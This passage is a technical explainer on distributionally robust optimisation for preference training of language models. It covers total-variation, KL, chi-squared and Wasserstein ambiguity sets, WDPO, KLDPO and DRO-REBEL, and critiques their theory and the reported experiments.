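GraphDPO best suits feedback with many ties, such as test results and coarse grades. It can also handle comparisons that don't form layers. For example, if people have compared only A with B and C with D, the loss reduces to ordinary DPO on those two pairs. Liu and colleagues propose giving uncertain comparisons a weight between 0 and 1, but they have not yet tested this or trained on human preferences.

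## Distributionally robust optimisation: training against the worst nearby distribution

Pairwise and listwise losses are averages over the training data, so a policy can have a low average loss and still do badly on rare kinds of comparison. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) replaces this average with the highest average loss under any distribution close to the data. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the idea to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of how many papers a newsvendor should order when he knows only the mean and variance of demand.

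### The min-max problem

Let $z$ be one training example, such as a prompt with a chosen and a rejected response, and let $\ell(\theta; z)$ be its loss. The nominal distribution $\hat P$ puts weight $1/n$ on each of the $n$ examples in the dataset. Ordinary training minimises the average loss under $\hat P$, while DRO solves

$$\min_\theta \;\max_{Q:\, D(Q,\hat P)\le\rho}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta; z)\big].$$

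The ambiguity set contains every distribution $Q$ whose distance $D$ from $\hat P$ is at most the radius $\rho$. Training is like a game in which the trainer picks a policy and an adversary then picks the distribution in the set that gives that policy the highest average loss. After training, the policy's average loss can't exceed the robust loss if the distribution it meets is in the set, but there is no such guarantee for distributions outside the set.

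A radius of zero gives ordinary training. With a very large radius, the adversary can put all the weight on the worst possible example, so distributionally robust optimisation becomes classical worst-case optimisation. *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) points this out for Wasserstein sets.

The inner maximisation ranges over infinitely many distributions, but for the usual distances it reduces to a formula or a search over one or two numbers. If the adversary can only reweight examples, the trainer computes the losses at each step, finds the worst-case weights, and takes an ordinary gradient step with them. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares this with AdaBoost, an older algorithm that also repeatedly shifts weight towards the examples it gets wrong.

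### Three ways to reweight the data

Suppose a policy has losses of 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 2.0 on four pairs, with a mean of 0.85. It orders the first two pairs correctly, misorders the third narrowly, and misorders the fourth badly.

**Total variation** measures how much probability mass has to move to turn one distribution into the other. With a radius of 0.25, the adversary can move the weight of exactly one pair, and the most damaging choice is to take it from the first pair and give it to the last. The worst-case loss is then $0.25 \times 0.4 + 0.25 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 2.0 = 1.30$. In general it equals

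$$\rho\,\max_i \ell_i + (1-\rho)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{1-\rho}(\ell),$$

where CVaR, the conditional value-at-risk, is the average of the worst $1-\rho$ share of the losses. All the extra weight goes to the single worst example, even in a dataset of a million pairs.

**KL divergence** spreads the extra weight more smoothly. For a fixed price $\tau$ on divergence, the adversary maximises $\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\hat P)$. This is the policy's problem from the DPO derivation, with the loss as the reward, the dataset as the reference policy and $\tau$ as $\beta$. The solution therefore has the same form, and the radius enters through a minimisation over $\tau$:

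$$q_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/\tau}}, \qquad \text{worst-case loss} = \min_{\tau>0}\Big\{\tau\rho + \tau\log\frac1n\sum_{i} e^{\ell_i/\tau}\Big\}.$$

At a temperature of $\tau = 1$, which corresponds to a radius of 0.286, the last pair gets 60% of the weight and the weighted loss is 1.41. At $\tau = 0.5$, the last pair gets 86% and the weighted loss is 1.81.

Fixing $\tau$ instead of $\rho$ avoids the minimisation, but the effective radius then changes during training. If all four losses fell to a tenth of their size, the last pair would get 28% of the weight at $\tau=1$, barely more than its original 25%.

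**Chi-squared divergence** is the average squared distance of the ratio $Q/\hat P$ from 1. While no weight reaches zero, the solution is

$$q_i = \frac1n\Big(1+\sqrt{\rho/V}\,(\ell_i-\bar\ell)\Big), \qquad \text{worst-case loss} = \bar\ell + \sqrt{\rho V},$$

where $\bar\ell$ is the mean loss and $V$ the variance of the losses, here 0.4875. For any radius, the dual formula is $\min_\eta\{\eta + \sqrt{1+\rho}\,\sqrt{\tfrac1n\sum_i (\ell_i-\eta)_+^2}\}$, where $(\cdot)_+$ replaces negative values with zero. Some papers put a factor of ½ in the definition, so one has to check the convention before comparing radii.

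| Ambiguity set | Weights on the four pairs | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.85 |
| Total variation, $\rho=0.25$ | 0, 0.25, 0.25, 0.50 | 1.30 |
| Chi-squared, $\rho=0.5$ | 0.09, 0.14, 0.24, 0.54 | 1.34 |
| KL, $\tau=1$ ($\rho=0.286$) | 0.10, 0.12, 0.18, 0.60 | 1.41 |

The chi-squared radius in the table equals the chi-squared distance between the total-variation solution and equal weights. The chi-squared constraint therefore allows the total-variation solution, but the chi-squared adversary found one that is slightly worse for the model.

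The chi-squared formula adds a multiple of the standard deviation of the losses to their mean. Blanchet and colleagues show that KL gives nearly the same form at small radii, with a worst-case loss of about $\bar\ell+\sqrt{2\rho V}$. At the radius of 0.286, this approximation gives 1.38, close to the exact value of 1.41. Robust training of this kind therefore favours policies whose losses are even across the data.

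DPO already gives more gradient weight to pairs with higher loss, and DRO's reweighting strengthens this. The DPO gradient weights a pair with loss $\ell$ by $1-e^{-\ell}$, so the last pair accounts for 45% of the total gradient weight even without DRO. The KL weights raise its share to 77%.

### Why these sets stay inside the dataset

KL and chi-squared divergence both depend on the ratio $Q/\hat P$, and both are infinite if $Q$ gives any probability to an example that has zero probability under $\hat P$. When $\hat P$ is the empirical distribution of a dataset, every example not in the data has zero probability, including a new prompt, a different response, or even a recorded pair with its label reversed, so the adversary can only reweight the recorded examples.

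Total variation, by contrast, stays finite when $Q$ includes new examples. With a radius of 0.25, an unrestricted adversary could put a quarter of the weight on any conceivable pair. If the worst such pair had a loss of 5, the robust loss in the example would be 2.05 instead of 1.30. Kuhn and colleagues note that most work restricts the set to outcomes that the nominal distribution already contains. Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025) use this restricted version in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* when they reweight the examples in each minibatch.

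Wu and colleagues apply the unrestricted version to the ranking of a single list instead of a whole dataset, so their adversary can choose orders that do not appear in the data. A list of $K$ responses has only $K!$ possible orders, so the worst one is easy to define.

### Moving examples with Wasserstein distance

Wasserstein distance starts from a cost $c(z,z')$ for turning example $z$ into example $z'$. The distance between two distributions is the lowest total cost of reshaping one into the other, as if probability were sand. The dual formula is

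$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\Big\{\lambda\rho + \frac1n\sum_i \max_{z}\big[\ell(\theta;z) - \lambda\, c(z,z_i)\big]\Big\}.$$

For each recorded example $z_i$, the adversary looks for a replacement with a higher loss, subject to a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of cost. The replacement need not be in the dataset.

Suppose the adversary can only reverse labels, at a cost of 1 per pair. With a radius of 0.25, it can reverse one of the four pairs. It picks the first because the policy is most confident about that pair. Reversing the label raises the pair's loss from 0.2 to 1.71 and the mean loss to 1.23. Reversing the last pair would lower its loss from 2.0 to 0.15. This adversary therefore targets pairs the policy gets right, unlike the reweighting adversaries, which exploit the pairs it already gets wrong.

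More often the adversary may shift the content of an example but not its label. For a log-linear policy, the score gap in the DPO loss is $w^\top\phi$, where $\phi$ is the difference between the features of the two responses and $w = \beta(\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}})$. If the cost is the Euclidean distance that $\phi$ moves, a result that Blanchet and colleagues present for linear classifiers gives a worst-case loss of

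$$\bar\ell + \rho\,\|w\|.$$

Robust training is then equivalent to adding a penalty for moving the parameters away from the reference policy. With $\|w\|=1$ and $\rho=0.25$, the robust loss in the example is 1.10. The adversary gets close to this value by moving a tiny fraction of the data extremely far, which is an unrealistic model of how preferences change.

The cost function determines which changes count as small. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the cost can encode knowledge of the task, such as the distance a robot arm must travel. On numerical data, *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) found that Wasserstein sets gave more realistic worst cases than sets based on a divergence. Text has no such natural distance. Adding "not" to an answer hardly changes its wording but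 can make it wrong. Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, warns that the transport cost in robust DPO may not match what people consider similar.

### What can shift in preference data

The probability of a labelled pair is the product of three factors:

$$P(x)\;\cdot\;P(y_1,y_2\mid x)\;\cdot\;P(\text{label}\mid x,y_1,y_2).$$

The prompts, the responses and the labels can each change while the other two stay the same. The data may also come from several groups of people, each with its own distribution of all three, and the proportions of the groups may change.

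An ambiguity set around whole examples doesn't distinguish between these shifts. KLDPO places a KL ball around the entire preference distribution, and WDPO places a Wasserstein ball around it, so the adversary can use the full radius on whichever shift raises the loss most. Other methods allow only one kind of shift, and some, such as Dr. DPO, focus on erroneous pairs.

| What shifts | Example | Methods |
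|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Users ask for more reasoning than the data contain | Mandal and colleagues |
| Responses | The policy no longer writes like the model that produced the data | Sampling new lists from the policy, as in Wu and colleagues' online method |
| Labels, given the responses | Annotators make mistakes or disagree | Dr. DPO for pairs, Wu and colleagues for rankings |
| Mix of groups | A minority of the annotators resembles most of the users | Group-robust training |
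| Any of these | A product launches in a new country | KLDPO, WDPO |

A method's ambiguity set doesn't always match its stated purpose. Mandal and colleagues aim for robustness to new prompts, but for reward modelling and DPO they reweight whole examples, so a pair with a wrong label can gain as much weight as one with a rare prompt. When they train a policy with a reward model, the policy generates new responses to each prompt, so the adversary can reweight only the prompts.

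### Choosing the radius and paying for it

A larger radius covers more distributions but lowers performance on the original one. In the earlier example, where 80% of people preferred response A to response B, ordinary DPO's average loss rose from 0.50 to 1.19 on a population where only 30% preferred A. With a total variation radius of 0.1, the worst case is a population in which 70% prefer A, so the policy learns a score gap of $\log(0.7/0.3)=0.85$ instead of 1.39. Compared with ordinary DPO, its loss rises from 0.50 to 0.53 on the original population and falls from 1.19 to 0.95 on the other.

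The radius would have to be 0.5 to cover the second population. But at any radius of 0.3 or more, the set includes an even split, and the best robust policy gives A and B the same score. Its loss is then 0.69 on both populations, the same as before training, so a radius large enough to cover the second population would prevent the policy from learning anything from the data.

There are several standard ways to choose a radius:

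- **Concentration bounds** give a radius at which the set contains the true distribution with, say, 95% probability. Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, point out that for Wasserstein sets this radius depends on properties of the unknown distribution. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) adds that such radii can be conservative, and lists resampling and validation among the more adaptive alternatives.
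- **The bootstrap** resamples the dataset many times, measures how far each resample lies from the original, and takes a high quantile of these distances. *On Over-Conservatism Under Low-Probability Extreme Events* (2026) uses this method, and combines Wasserstein distance with KL to make the set less conservative when the data contain rare extreme events.
- **Coverage on held-out data** tests whether the robust loss works as an upper bound. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) chooses a radius at which the robust loss is at least as high as the actual mean loss on 90% or more of the validation batches.

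The first two methods deal with sampling error, which is a minor problem in preference training. Kuhn and colleagues report that for KL-type sets, the right radius for handling sampling error shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. With 60,000 pairs whose losses vary as much as the four in the example, a 95% bound would raise the mean loss by only about 0.005. Resampling the training data can't show how future users will differ from past annotators. The coverage method can help only if the held-out data come from the new population.

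One can instead choose the radius by starting from a group that the policy should serve well. If the group makes up a fifth of the data, its distribution lies at a distance of 0.8 from the whole dataset in total variation, 1.61 in KL and 4 in chi-squared divergence. Each of these radii is large enough that the worst-case distribution in the four-pair example would put all its weight on the last pair.

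Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) prove in *DORO* that the average loss on the worst fifth of the examples is an upper bound on the average loss of any group at least that large, so minimising it protects such groups without anyone having to identify them. They also give a chi-squared radius that gives the same guarantee, but for a fifth of the data it is 16 on the scale used here, four times what is needed. The worst fifth is still a pessimistic stand-in for a real group, which will also contain easy examples. If the groups are known, the trainer can restrict the adversary to changing their proportions.

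### When the worst examples are mistakes

A pair can have a high loss because it reflects a rare but genuine preference, or because its label is wrong. If the last pair in the example is mislabelled, the policy already orders it correctly, and its loss under the correct label is 0.15. But the KL weights still put 77% of the gradient into making the policy worse on that pair.

Zhai and colleagues tested how much this matters on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. On the original 5,049 training examples, two DRO methods had lower and much less stable accuracy than ordinary training, even on the worst-served demographic group. They then removed 1,000 examples in five rounds, each time retraining an ordinary model and dropping the 200 examples with the highest loss. On the remaining data, DRO performed well and was stable. Randomly flipping 20% of the remaining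 labels hurt ordinary training slightly and DRO badly. The label-flipping test is the cleaner evidence, because the removal step probably discarded some hard but correct examples too.

Giving more weight to high-loss examples can still help when some labels are wrong. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) flipped 10% and 20% of the labels in CIFAR-10, an image dataset, and found that this weighting still beat both random reweighting and no reweighting. Its explanation is that mislabelled images have erratic losses during training, while images from under-represented groups have consistently high ones. This is less reassuring for preference data, because training often makes only a few passes over the pairs, which leaves little time for the difference to show, and because annotators' errors can be systematic, for example when they favour longer answers.

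Blanchet and colleagues trace the conflict to timing. DRO prepares for a change that happens after training, so it assumes the worst. Robust statistics, the older field that deals with outliers, tries to undo damage that happened before training, so it looks for the nearby distribution that fits *best*:

$$\min_\theta\;\min_{Q:\,D(Q,\hat P)\le\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta;z)\big].$$

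With KL, this reverses the sign in the exponent, so the weights become proportional to $e^{-\ell_i/\tau}$. At $\tau=1$ the last pair's weight falls to 7% and the weighted loss to 0.51. *Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels* (2025) trains classifiers this way, on the assumption that high-loss examples are more likely to be mislabelled. However, this weighting also reduces how much the policy learns from rare but valid preferences.

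Some methods combine the two approaches. Zhai and colleagues' method, DORO, drops a fixed share of the highest-loss examples from each batch and applies DRO to the rest. If it drops the last of the four pairs, total variation with a radius of 0.25 gives a robust loss of 0.62 on the other three, with most of the weight on the pair with loss 0.8. DORO improved accuracy and stability on COMPAS. But the trainer has to guess the share of bad examples, and the guarantee holds only if the guess is at least as high as the true share.

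*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas, 2025) treats corruption before training and shift after it as separate problems. It uses a Wasserstein set for the shift and an outlier-resistant estimate of the mean for the corruption. If an adversary has replaced a fraction $\epsilon$ of the data, the error in the robust loss is at most proportional to $\sqrt\epsilon$. The proof covers convex losses of a linear score, which would include DPO with a log-linear policy but not with a neural network.

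DORO still relies on each example's loss, which can't distinguish a wrong label from an unusual but sincere one. A second annotator can often tell them apart. If annotators similar to the first give the pair the same label, that label probably reflects a real preference, and the policy should learn from it.

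## Robustness to a shift in the whole preference distribution: Wasserstein DPO and KL DPO

A model's users may differ from its annotators in what they ask, which responses they see and which they prefer. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) presents two versions of DPO that guard against all three changes at once. Wasserstein DPO (WDPO) penalises a policy whose loss changes sharply with small changes in the input. KL DPO (KLDPO) gives more weight to pairs with a high loss.

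### One ambiguity set for prompts, responses and labels

Xu and colleagues treat each training example as a single object $z = (x, y_1, y_2, c)$, where $c$ records which response won. Sampling from the nominal distribution means drawing a prompt $x$, then two independent responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ from the model before preference training, then the label $c$ from the Bradley–Terry model. The ambiguity set is a ball of radius $\rho$ around this joint distribution, measured in Wasserstein distance for WDPO and in KL divergence for KLDPO.

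In the paper's example, a user feels stressed at work and asks for advice. One response offers sympathy and the other practical steps, such as setting priorities and talking to a manager. If most annotators prefer sympathy, DPO trains the model to give sympathy, and the model does badly with a population that wants practical steps. A robust policy should do tolerably well with both populations.

With a joint set, the trainer doesn't have to know in advance what will change, or which annotator belongs to which group. But the adversary can then use the whole radius to change a reliable part of the data. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) argues against a joint set because uncertainty about prompts and responses shrinks as a team collects more data, while disagreement about preferences does not. Its method therefore lets the adversary change only the labels. *TPO* (2026)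 keeps the Wasserstein approach but separates the label distribution, the prompt distribution and the group weights, and makes the loss robust to shifts in each one in turn.

### WDPO: penalising sensitivity to the input

No trainer can search over every distribution in a Wasserstein ball, so Xu and colleagues use an approximation. Suppose the adversary moves example $z_i$ by a small step $\delta_i$. The loss then changes by about $\nabla_z \ell(z_i)^\top \delta_i$. If the steps may have a mean squared length of at most $\rho^2$, the adversary does best by moving each example along its own gradient, in proportion to the gradient's length. The mean loss rises by $\rho$ times the root-mean-square length of the gradients, so the approximate robust loss is

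$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{WDPO}} \approx \frac1n\sum_i \ell(\theta; z_i) + \rho_0\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_i \|\nabla_z \ell(\theta; z_i)\|^2}.$$

One training step has four parts:

1. Compute the ordinary DPO loss of each pair in the batch.
2. Compute the gradient of each loss with respect to the input (not the parameters), and its squared length.
3. Add the penalty, scaled by the coefficient $\rho_0$.
4. Differentiate the total with respect to the parameters and update the policy.

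The second step can't be applied directly to text, because tokens are integers and the loss has no gradient with respect to them. According to the appendix, the code instead takes the gradient at the output of the embedding layer, the network's first layer, which turns each token into a vector. The adversary shifts these vectors, usually to points that don't correspond to any token. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* credits this line of work with modelling preference shift geometrically. In practice the geometry is that of token embeddings, where a small move needn't resemble any change that occurs when a product gains new users.

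The preference label has no embedding, so the practical version of WDPO can't reverse it. This is a large departure from the definition, whose ambiguity set includes populations that prefer practical steps to sympathy. The penalty covers only slight changes to the text's representation.

The code also changes the formula. Each GPU holds only a few pairs at a time, so the average under the square root would be very noisy. Xu and colleagues drop the square root, which lets each GPU add $\rho_0\|\nabla_z\ell(\theta; z_i)\|^2$ to each pair's loss separately. They justify this as an upper bound because $\sqrt{a} < a$ when $a > 1$, but the inequality reverses when $0 < a < 1$. For example, the four pairs from the previous section have losses of 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 2.0. If the score gap of each pair has an input gradient of length 1, the gradient of the loss has length $1-e^{-\ell}$, and the mean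 squared length is 0.30. With $\rho_0 = 0.25$, the original penalty raises the mean loss from 0.85 to 0.99, while the version in the code raises it only to 0.92.

The approximation holds only for small radii. The theorem behind it, from Gao and colleagues (2022), assumes a radius that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, which leaves an error of order $1/n$. A shrinking radius suits sampling error, but not a lasting gap between annotators and future users. Xu and colleagues tune $\rho_0$, with values ranging from 0.005 for Llama models to 100 for GPT-2, so it no longer measures how large a shift the policy can withstand.

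WDPO also takes a lot of computation, because each step needs two gradient computations and the second requires differentiating through the first. Xu and colleagues left WDPO out of their experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model because they lacked the computing resources.

### KLDPO: reweighting pairs within a batch

KLDPO is simpler. After computing the DPO losses in a batch, the trainer gives each pair the weight

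$$q_i \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{\ell(\theta; z_i) - \bar\ell}{\tau}\right)$$

and takes a gradient step on the weighted loss. These are the worst-case weights for a KL ball at a fixed temperature $\tau$. (Subtracting the mean loss $\bar\ell$ makes no difference once the weights sum to one.)

In practice, a pair's weight depends on its batch. Computing the exact worst-case weight would require comparing the pair with the whole dataset, but KLDPO compares it with only the 63 or 127 others in its batch, so the hardest pair in an easy batch still gains weight. Xu and colleagues collect the losses from all GPUs before computing the mean. Without this step, the weights would be very noisy, and if each GPU processed one pair at a time, every weight would be 1 and KLDPO would be ordinary DPO.

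The effect of the temperature $\tau$ depends on the scale of the losses. For the Llama models, Xu and colleagues set $\beta = 0.01$, which makes the implicit scores small and keeps the losses close to 0.69 early in training. Let $\Delta_i$ be the log-ratio of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. For small scores, the loss falls by about 0.005 for each unit of $\Delta_i$. At $\tau = 0.005$, which they used for the 3- and 8-billion-parameter models, the weight is therefore roughly proportional to $e^{-\Delta_i}$. A pair whose $\Delta_i$ is 5 lower than another's gets almost 150 times the weight. Log-ratios add up over hundreds of tokens, so differences of this size are likely, and a few pairs may dominate each batch. At $\tau = 0.1$, the higher of the two values they used for the 1-billion-parameter model, the same difference changes the weight by only 28%.

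These weights can prepare the policy for people with different preferences, which WDPO's penalty can't do. This works only if some annotators already share those preferences, because a KL adversary can't add new examples.

### What the theory guarantees

The theorems concern the exact robust losses, not the two algorithms. They assume a log-linear policy with $d$ known features of length at most 1, and parameters of length at most $B$. They also need a coverage assumption. For every distribution $P$ in the ambiguity set,

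$$\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\psi(x,y_1)-\psi(x,y_2))(\psi(x,y_1)-\psi(x,y_2))^\top\big] \succeq \lambda I, \qquad \lambda > 0,$$

where $\psi$ is the feature vector. In words, the pairs must differ in every direction of feature space, even after the adversary has changed the distribution. This gets harder to satisfy as the radius grows, because the adversary can concentrate on pairs that differ in only a few features.

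Let $\theta_W$ minimise the true WDPO loss and $\hat\theta_W$ the loss on $n$ pairs. Xu and colleagues state that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\|\hat\theta_W - \theta_W\|^2 \le \frac{1}{\gamma\lambda}\sqrt{\frac{8K^2\log(2/\delta)}{n}}, \qquad \gamma = \beta^2\sigma(4\beta B)\,\sigma(-4\beta B), \quad K = -\log\sigma(-4\beta B).$$

The bound on WDPO's squared error shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$, so the bound on its error shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for ordinary DPO. Halving the bound on the error therefore takes four times as many pairs with DPO and sixteen times as many with WDPO. KLDPO has the same rate as WDPO, but its constant grows exponentially as the temperature falls. With a maximum loss of only 0.7 and a temperature of 0.005, the exponential factor in the bound on the squared error is $e^{70}$.

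The slower rate comes from the method of proof. For DPO, the gradient at the true parameters is an average of $n$ independent terms with mean zero, so its size is about $1/\sqrt n$. The loss is curved, so a gradient error of this size moves the minimum by a similar amount. For WDPO, the adversary's choice depends on the data and the policy, so the gradient is no longer a simple average. Xu and colleagues instead show that the robust loss on the sample is within about $1/\sqrt n$ of the true one. Near its minimum, a curved function rises with the square of the distance, so this loss gap limits the squared error to about $1/\sqrt n$ and the error itself to about $n^{-1/4}$. They leave open whether a better proof could recover the DPO rate.

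Sahu and Wells (2025), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, found a gap in this proof. The inequality that links the sample loss to the true loss holds for a policy chosen before anyone sees the data, but Xu and colleagues apply it to $\hat\theta_W$, which depends on the data. Proving the inequality for all policies at once would repair the argument, but this adds a factor that grows with $d$.

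The original bound also depends implicitly on $d$, as Sahu and Wells point out. The difference between two feature vectors has a squared length of at most 4, so the $d$ eigenvalues of the matrix in the coverage assumption sum to at most 4 and $\lambda$ can't exceed $4/d$. With ten features, $\beta = 0.1$, $B = 1$ and the largest possible $\lambda$, the stated 95% bound is uninformative below about 1.7 million pairs, because it exceeds 4, the largest squared distance between any two policies in the class.

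Even a tight bound would show only that the trained policy is close to the best robust policy for the chosen radius. How well this policy serves a new population depends on whether that population lies inside the ball, which none of the experiments measures.

### DRO-REBEL: regression on reward differences

Sahu and Wells try to recover the faster rate by changing the loss. They start from REBEL, a method from 2024 that trains in rounds. In round $t$, the current policy $\pi_t$ writes two responses to each prompt and a reward model scores them. The next policy minimises

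$$\ell(\theta; z) = \left(\frac1\eta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_t(y_1\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_t(y_2\mid x)}\right] - \big[r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big]\right)^2.$$

The first bracket, including its factor, is a difference of implicit scores in which $1/\eta$ replaces $\beta$ and the current policy is the reference policy. DPO requires only a label for which response won, whereas REBEL fits the score difference to the size of the reward gap. If the reward gap is 2, REBEL's loss is 2.25 for a score difference of 0.5 and 1 for a difference of 3. DPO's loss would keep falling as the difference grew.

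DRO-REBEL replaces the average of this loss with its worst case over a ball of distributions. The Wasserstein and KL versions use the same approximations as WDPO and KLDPO. For a chi-squared ball, the trainer computes the exact worst case for each batch by sorting the losses and finding one number by binary search. In all three versions, the ambiguity set covers prompts, responses and reward gaps together. The KL and chi-squared versions give more weight to pairs with a large regression error, so one very inaccurate reward score can receive a lot of weight.

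The squared loss removes the factor $\gamma$ from the bounds because its curvature is the same everywhere, while the curvature of the DPO loss fades as the score gap grows. More importantly, Sahu and Wells prove that the parameter error shrinks like $\sqrt{d/n}$, up to logarithmic factors, for the Wasserstein and KL versions, by working with the gradient of the robust loss instead of its value. In the Wasserstein case, the dual formula reduces the adversary's response to a single number, the penalty for moving probability, and the proof only has to control the gradient over all values of that number.

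DRO-REBEL improves on the $n^{-1/4}$ rate, but for a different loss and under extra conditions. Coverage must hold in every round, even though the pairs of responses sampled from the policy differ less as it becomes more deterministic. The KL result also requires some noise in the observed rewards, and its constant is still exponential. Sahu and Wells list the faster rate for WDPO and KLDPO among their contributions, but in their discussion and conclusion they call the extension to DPO losses a conjecture. That extension is best treated as open, as is the faster rate for the chi-squared version, for which they prove only the slower rate. They conclude that robustness has "no statistical efficiency cost" in REBEL, which is true of the rate but not of the constants.

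### Shifting from fear to anger

The most controlled experiment uses GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Xu and colleagues trained one copy to score text for five emotions and another to continue short texts from the same dataset. The second copy wrote two continuations of each four-token prompt. A mixture of the fear and anger scores then determined the preference labels:

$$r_\alpha = \alpha\, r_{\text{anger}} + (1-\alpha)\, r_{\text{fear}}.$$

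Xu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.1 in training, so the simulated annotators mostly preferred fear, and varied it from 0 to 1 at test time. They repeated the experiment with a geometric mixture, $r_{\text{anger}}^{\alpha}\, r_{\text{fear}}^{1-\alpha}$.

DPO did best when the test mixture was close to the training mixture, and its reward dropped sharply as the preference moved towards anger. The rewards of WDPO and KLDPO stayed fairly level and were higher than DPO's under the shift. Sahu and Wells reran the test on 64 held-out prompts. They described the gains of WDPO and KLDPO over DPO as modest, reported larger gains for the robust REBEL variants, and found the chi-squared variant the most stable.

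This does test preference shift, because only the quality that the simulated users want changes. The test is narrow, however, because for the first mixture a policy's average reward is linear in $\alpha$, running from its average fear score to its average anger score. Those two scores therefore determine the whole curve, and a flat curve means that the policy expresses as much anger as fear.

The comparison may also favour the robust methods. Emotion scores lie between 0 and 1, so the scores of two continuations differ by at most 1. If Xu and colleagues sampled the labels from the Bradley–Terry model without rescaling the scores, as their description suggests, even the clearest pair had at least a 27% chance of a reversed label. They then trained for 40 epochs, so anything that slows overfitting could help. Their plots show three settings of each robust method but only one DPO run. A DPO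 run with earlier stopping or a larger $\beta$ would show how much of the gain comes from robustness to the shift.

### Unseen objectives from a reward model

The second experiment uses ArmoRM, a reward model that scores text on 19 objectives, such as honesty and verbosity, and combines them into an overall score. Xu and colleagues sampled two responses per prompt from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, using prompts from HelpSteer2, and labelled the pairs with an equal mixture of two objectives. They trained one set of models for each of three such mixtures and evaluated them on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, honesty and the overall score.

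WDPO and KLDPO beat DPO on all five scores with all three mixtures. Xu and colleagues count three of the five scores as unseen in training. That count is right for the third mixture, which combined correctness and helpfulness. But the first combined truthfulness and complexity, so none of the five scores directly affected its labels. Sahu and Wells used a similar set-up with 128 test prompts. They also found that WDPO and KLDPO recovered some performance on unseen objectives, and that robust REBEL did even better.

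Switching between objectives scored by the same reward model is a mild shift. A response that ArmoRM rates as truthful will often get a high honesty score too, and the overall score is built from the same objectives. The robust methods also did better on correctness and helpfulness when those were the training objectives. DRO normally gives up some performance on the nominal distribution in exchange for robustness to shifts, so a gain on both the training and the shifted objectives suggests that the penalty and the weights mainly improved training in general. Xu and colleagues also trained on equal mixtures of objectives and varied the proportions at evaluation. The robust methods again did better, and WDPO was particularly stable for the mixture of helpfulness and coherence.

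### The leaderboard results

For the third experiment, Xu and colleagues sampled ten responses to each HelpSteer2 prompt and paired the responses with the highest and lowest overall ArmoRM scores. They then tested the trained models on the six benchmarks of the OpenLLM Leaderboard v2. The table gives the fraction of correct answers. For the 1-billion-parameter model, the DPO result is from the run that stopped after two epochs.

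| Model and method | Instruction following | Mixed hard tasks | Competition maths | Graduate science | Multistep reasoning | Broad knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, DPO | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| 1B, KLDPO, $\tau=0.05$ | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| 1B, WDPO, $\rho_0=0.01$ | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| 3B, DPO | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
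| 3B, KLDPO, $\tau=0.005$ | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 3B, WDPO, $\rho_0=0.005$ | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| 8B, DPO | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| 8B, KLDPO, $\tau=0.005$ | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| 8B, KLDPO, $\tau=0.01$ | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.37 |

KLDPO's gains in instruction following are large for every model size, and the 8B model improves from 0.62 to 0.75. Its maths score rises from 0.03 to between 0.22 and 0.24, mostly because of algebra and pre-algebra, where it rises from about 0.05 to above 0.40. But its multistep reasoning score falls from 0.44 to 0.34–0.36. The drop comes from two of the three subtasks, tracking where people believe objects are (0.40 to 0.26) and assigning people to teams (0.35 to 0.24 or 0.28). WDPO's gains are smaller. Many of the other differences are only 0.01 or 0.02, and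 Xu and colleagues report no error bars.

These benchmarks show how well a model keeps its general abilities after preference training. They have correct answers, so they don't measure whether a different population would like the model's responses. The table has no scores from before training, so a higher score could reflect either new ability or less damage. Damage seems likely, because after DPO the 8B model scores lower in maths than the 1B model, and two more epochs of DPO cut the 8B model's instruction-following score from 0.62 to 0.53. KLDPO may have changed the original model less, since a low temperature takes weight away from pairs that the policy already orders correctly. Measuring how far each policy moved from the reference policy would test this.

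### A test against human preferences

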